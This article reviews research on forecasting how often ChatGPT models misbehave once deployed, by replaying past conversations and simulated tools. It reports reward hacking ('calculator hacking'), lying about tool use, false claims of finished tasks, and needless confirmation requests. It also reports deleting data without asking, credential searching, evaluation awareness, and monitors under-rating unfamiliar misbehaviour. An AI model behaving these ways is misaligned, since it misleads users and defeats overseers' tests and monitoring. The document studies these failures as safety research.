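The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore describe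 ordinary ChatGPT use better than they describe office work or programming.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. The GPT-5 graders judged only the last reply in each conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Knowledge of the outcomes could not have influenced these forecasts, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release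 the model.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts with. Both had made the method look better than it was.

### Measuring the size of an error

The rates differ so much between categories that a difference in percentage points says little. An error of five per 100,000 is trivial for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies and large for one that occurs four times. Williams and colleagues therefore use the symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast *f* and a measured rate *r*, it is

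max(*f*/*r*, *r*/*f*).

If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1×. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculate the rate for *K* failures in *N* replies as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). With no failures in 200,000 replies, the rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

For the registered tests they used a different score, the negative log-likelihood per reply:

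−[*K* log *f* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *f*)]/*N*.

The score is lower when the forecast assigns a higher probability to the observed count. It gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. Forecasting half the true rate raises the score about 100 times as much for a failure that occurs 100 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs once.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5×. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92%), compared with seven (54%) for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was correct for 84% of changes of at least 1.5×.

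Excluding the three extremism cases, for which Challenging Prompts could not give a direction, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one error was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the rate in actual use rose by about two thirds.

For changes smaller than 1.5×, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither was much better than chance. Small changes matter less, and some are probably noise, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large.

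### Predicting the rate

The 60 forecasts cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured rates was 0.91, and most were within a factor of two to five of those rates. OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5× and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others in every model, so even a crude forecast will put them in about the right order. The crudest forecast, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave at the rates measured for GPT-5.2, has a correlation of about 0.87 with the rates measured for GPT-5.4. The simulated rates have a correlation of about 0.88. The median error is about 1.5× for both forecasts. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for nine of the 20 categories.

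| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
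| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common in GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. In the last four rows, however, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

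Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, but it did not. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). The average depends heavily on one common failure, fabricated facts. The team had at first miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for this failure as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this number alone reversed the average result, which had favoured the simulation.

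The simulation did better than the previous rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the nine that changed less. The first group favours the simulation, because a forecast based on the previous rates assumes no change and so is always wrong by at least 1.5× there. But developers most need warning of these larger changes, which the previous rates cannot predict.

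The simulation was more accurate than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content that those prompts cover (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmation because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, were not statistically significantly more accurate than either alternative (*p* = 0.13 against Challenging Prompts and 0.64 against the previous rates).

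### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training rewards it.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The underestimate was dangerous because a developer who trusted it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, when it actually became three times as common. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

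Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit in step 3. When the team retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release, the audit found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand. But this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, which was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in these releases.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. To work out how common a missed behaviour could be, the researchers assumed that the audit notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. If there were up to ten new behaviours this common, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

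The assumption about the audit is strong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related test of the monitor that looks for misbehaviour in the company's internal coding work and rates its severity from 0 to 4. The researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and tested whether it still recognised severe cases of that category. It rated 95% of them 2 or higher, but fewer than half reached 3, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. A system can therefore detect unfamiliar misbehaviour but rate it too low to prompt human review.

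### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things than they asked the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. After GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers could separate the two causes by having it respond a second time to messages users had already sent it (5.4 → 5.4). If the simulation were perfect, the resulting rates would differ from the real ones only by chance.

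Suppose the rate of some failure is 10 per 100,000 in use, 5 in the 5.4 → 5.4 replay and 8 in the 5.4 → 5.2 replay that produced the forecast:

| Source of error | Comparison | Rates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 5.4 → 5.4 with real use | 5 and 10 | 2.0× |
| Prefixes | 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4 | 8 and 5 | 1.6× |
| Full forecast | 5.4 → 5.2 with real use | 8 and 10 | 1.25× |

Here the two errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the forecast is better than the simulation deserves.

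In the real data, Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main problem with the environment was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since changed this.

This is encouraging for the method because a developer can repair software but can't control what users ask. It also means requests changed little between these releases, at least in ways that affect misbehaviour. The releases were only months apart, and each model was similar to the one before.

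The period the conversations come from also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week while a single model was deployed than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers drew prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

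Another remedy is to multiply the old model's measured rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. This works only if both models react to the artificial conditions in the same way, so that the simulation distorts their rates by the same factor and the factor cancels. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both well below the measured rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is off by 1.2×, compared with 1.7× for the uncorrected simulated rate. For sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast slightly worse, lowering it from 92 to 81, when the measured rate was 110.

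### Simulating tools for agents

Replay is much harder when the model acts as an agent, running commands, editing files and contacting other services. One task can involve hundreds of these tool calls, and their results depend on files and systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, choosing only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code. The model that imitated the tools had four aids:

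- the original record of the task, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call, including any error messages
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the real responses to them
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything.

To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 was given the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the simulation used none of the four aids, and in 49.5% when it used all of them. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

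A judge can overlook a difference that still affects how often a model misbehaves, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a more relevant test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. Matching these rates is easier than forecasting because both sets came from the same model and period.

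The judge has since become harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42% of cases. This lower rate may be because a more capable judge is better at detecting simulation, in which case the model under test may be better at it too.

### Published forecasts and their outcomes

OpenAI now includes forecasts from replayed conversations in some of its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Outsiders could check these forecasts if the company later published the measured rates.

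So far, OpenAI has been slower to check its forecasts than to publish them. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards were applied, and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in such estimates. Two months later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's measured rates. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future.

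The GPT-5.6 card also forecasts how GPT-5.6 Sol will behave in ChatGPT conversations. Compared with GPT-5.5, it forecasts 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant at *p* < 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. Among 20 categories, about two would count as significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

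To check the environment, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for deception and similar misbehaviour. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but not several of the others. The environment therefore still causes errors for the kinds of behaviour where the GPT-5.4 forecasts were worst.

The closest thing to a published outcome comes from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding. The simulation suggested that the new model would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's real work inside the company, it saw increases of a similar size. This supports the method, but some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the simulation already included some information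 about how employees would use the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts behaviour only for internal Codex tasks. Its safety and alignment chapters have no forecast for ChatGPT and don't compare the GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts with later measurements. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 past tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a 53% reduction. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. One category, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common.

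If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, part of this improvement will not carry over to real work. In the replayed Codex tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. In replayed ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, GPT-5.2 mentioned or suspected a test about as rarely as in real use. OpenAI repeated the Codex comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but Astra may have suspected a test without writing it down.

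### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside a company can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, whose contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The misbehaviour rates forecast from these replies were off from the measured rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time.

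Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat prompts triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, although none of the models in the original conversations did this. This suggests that old conversations can expose new faults. In 95% of cases, the forecasts were off by at most about a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one but not much more.

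The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight kinds of deception and similar misbehaviour, so the size of the gap is unclear. The gap exists because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

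They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 10,000 replies per model contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations about serious risks. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, so ordinary chats may not reveal how a model behaves in dangerous situations. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models, though another OpenAI judge produced almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll also had no misbehaviour rates from deployment for the other companies' models, so this comparison doesn't show that WildChat can be used to forecast those rates.

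### Errors that the comparison cannot reveal

Comparing a forecast with a later measurement is a better check than most safety tests get, but the same graders label the simulated and the real replies. If they miss half of all harassment cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. Agreement between forecast and measurement therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the graders are accurate.

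The replay also stops after one reply. In real use, a model's answer affects what the user writes next, and some harms build up slowly. Encouraging emotional dependence is a likely example. GPT-5.4 did it three times as often as the simulation predicted, although the single-reply design may not be the reason. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

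The method also misses failures too rare to appear in the sample, and even a much larger sample would contain only what people asked an older model. If a new model is the first that can reliably run a company's accounts, few past conversations will contain such a request, because users had learned that it didn't work. The simulation will therefore contain hardly any of the mistakes the new model could make with the money. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

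The researchers tested the method only on their own company's models, and they encourage other developers to test how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their models. A company with a different mix of users, or one launching its first product with no past users, might get quite different results.
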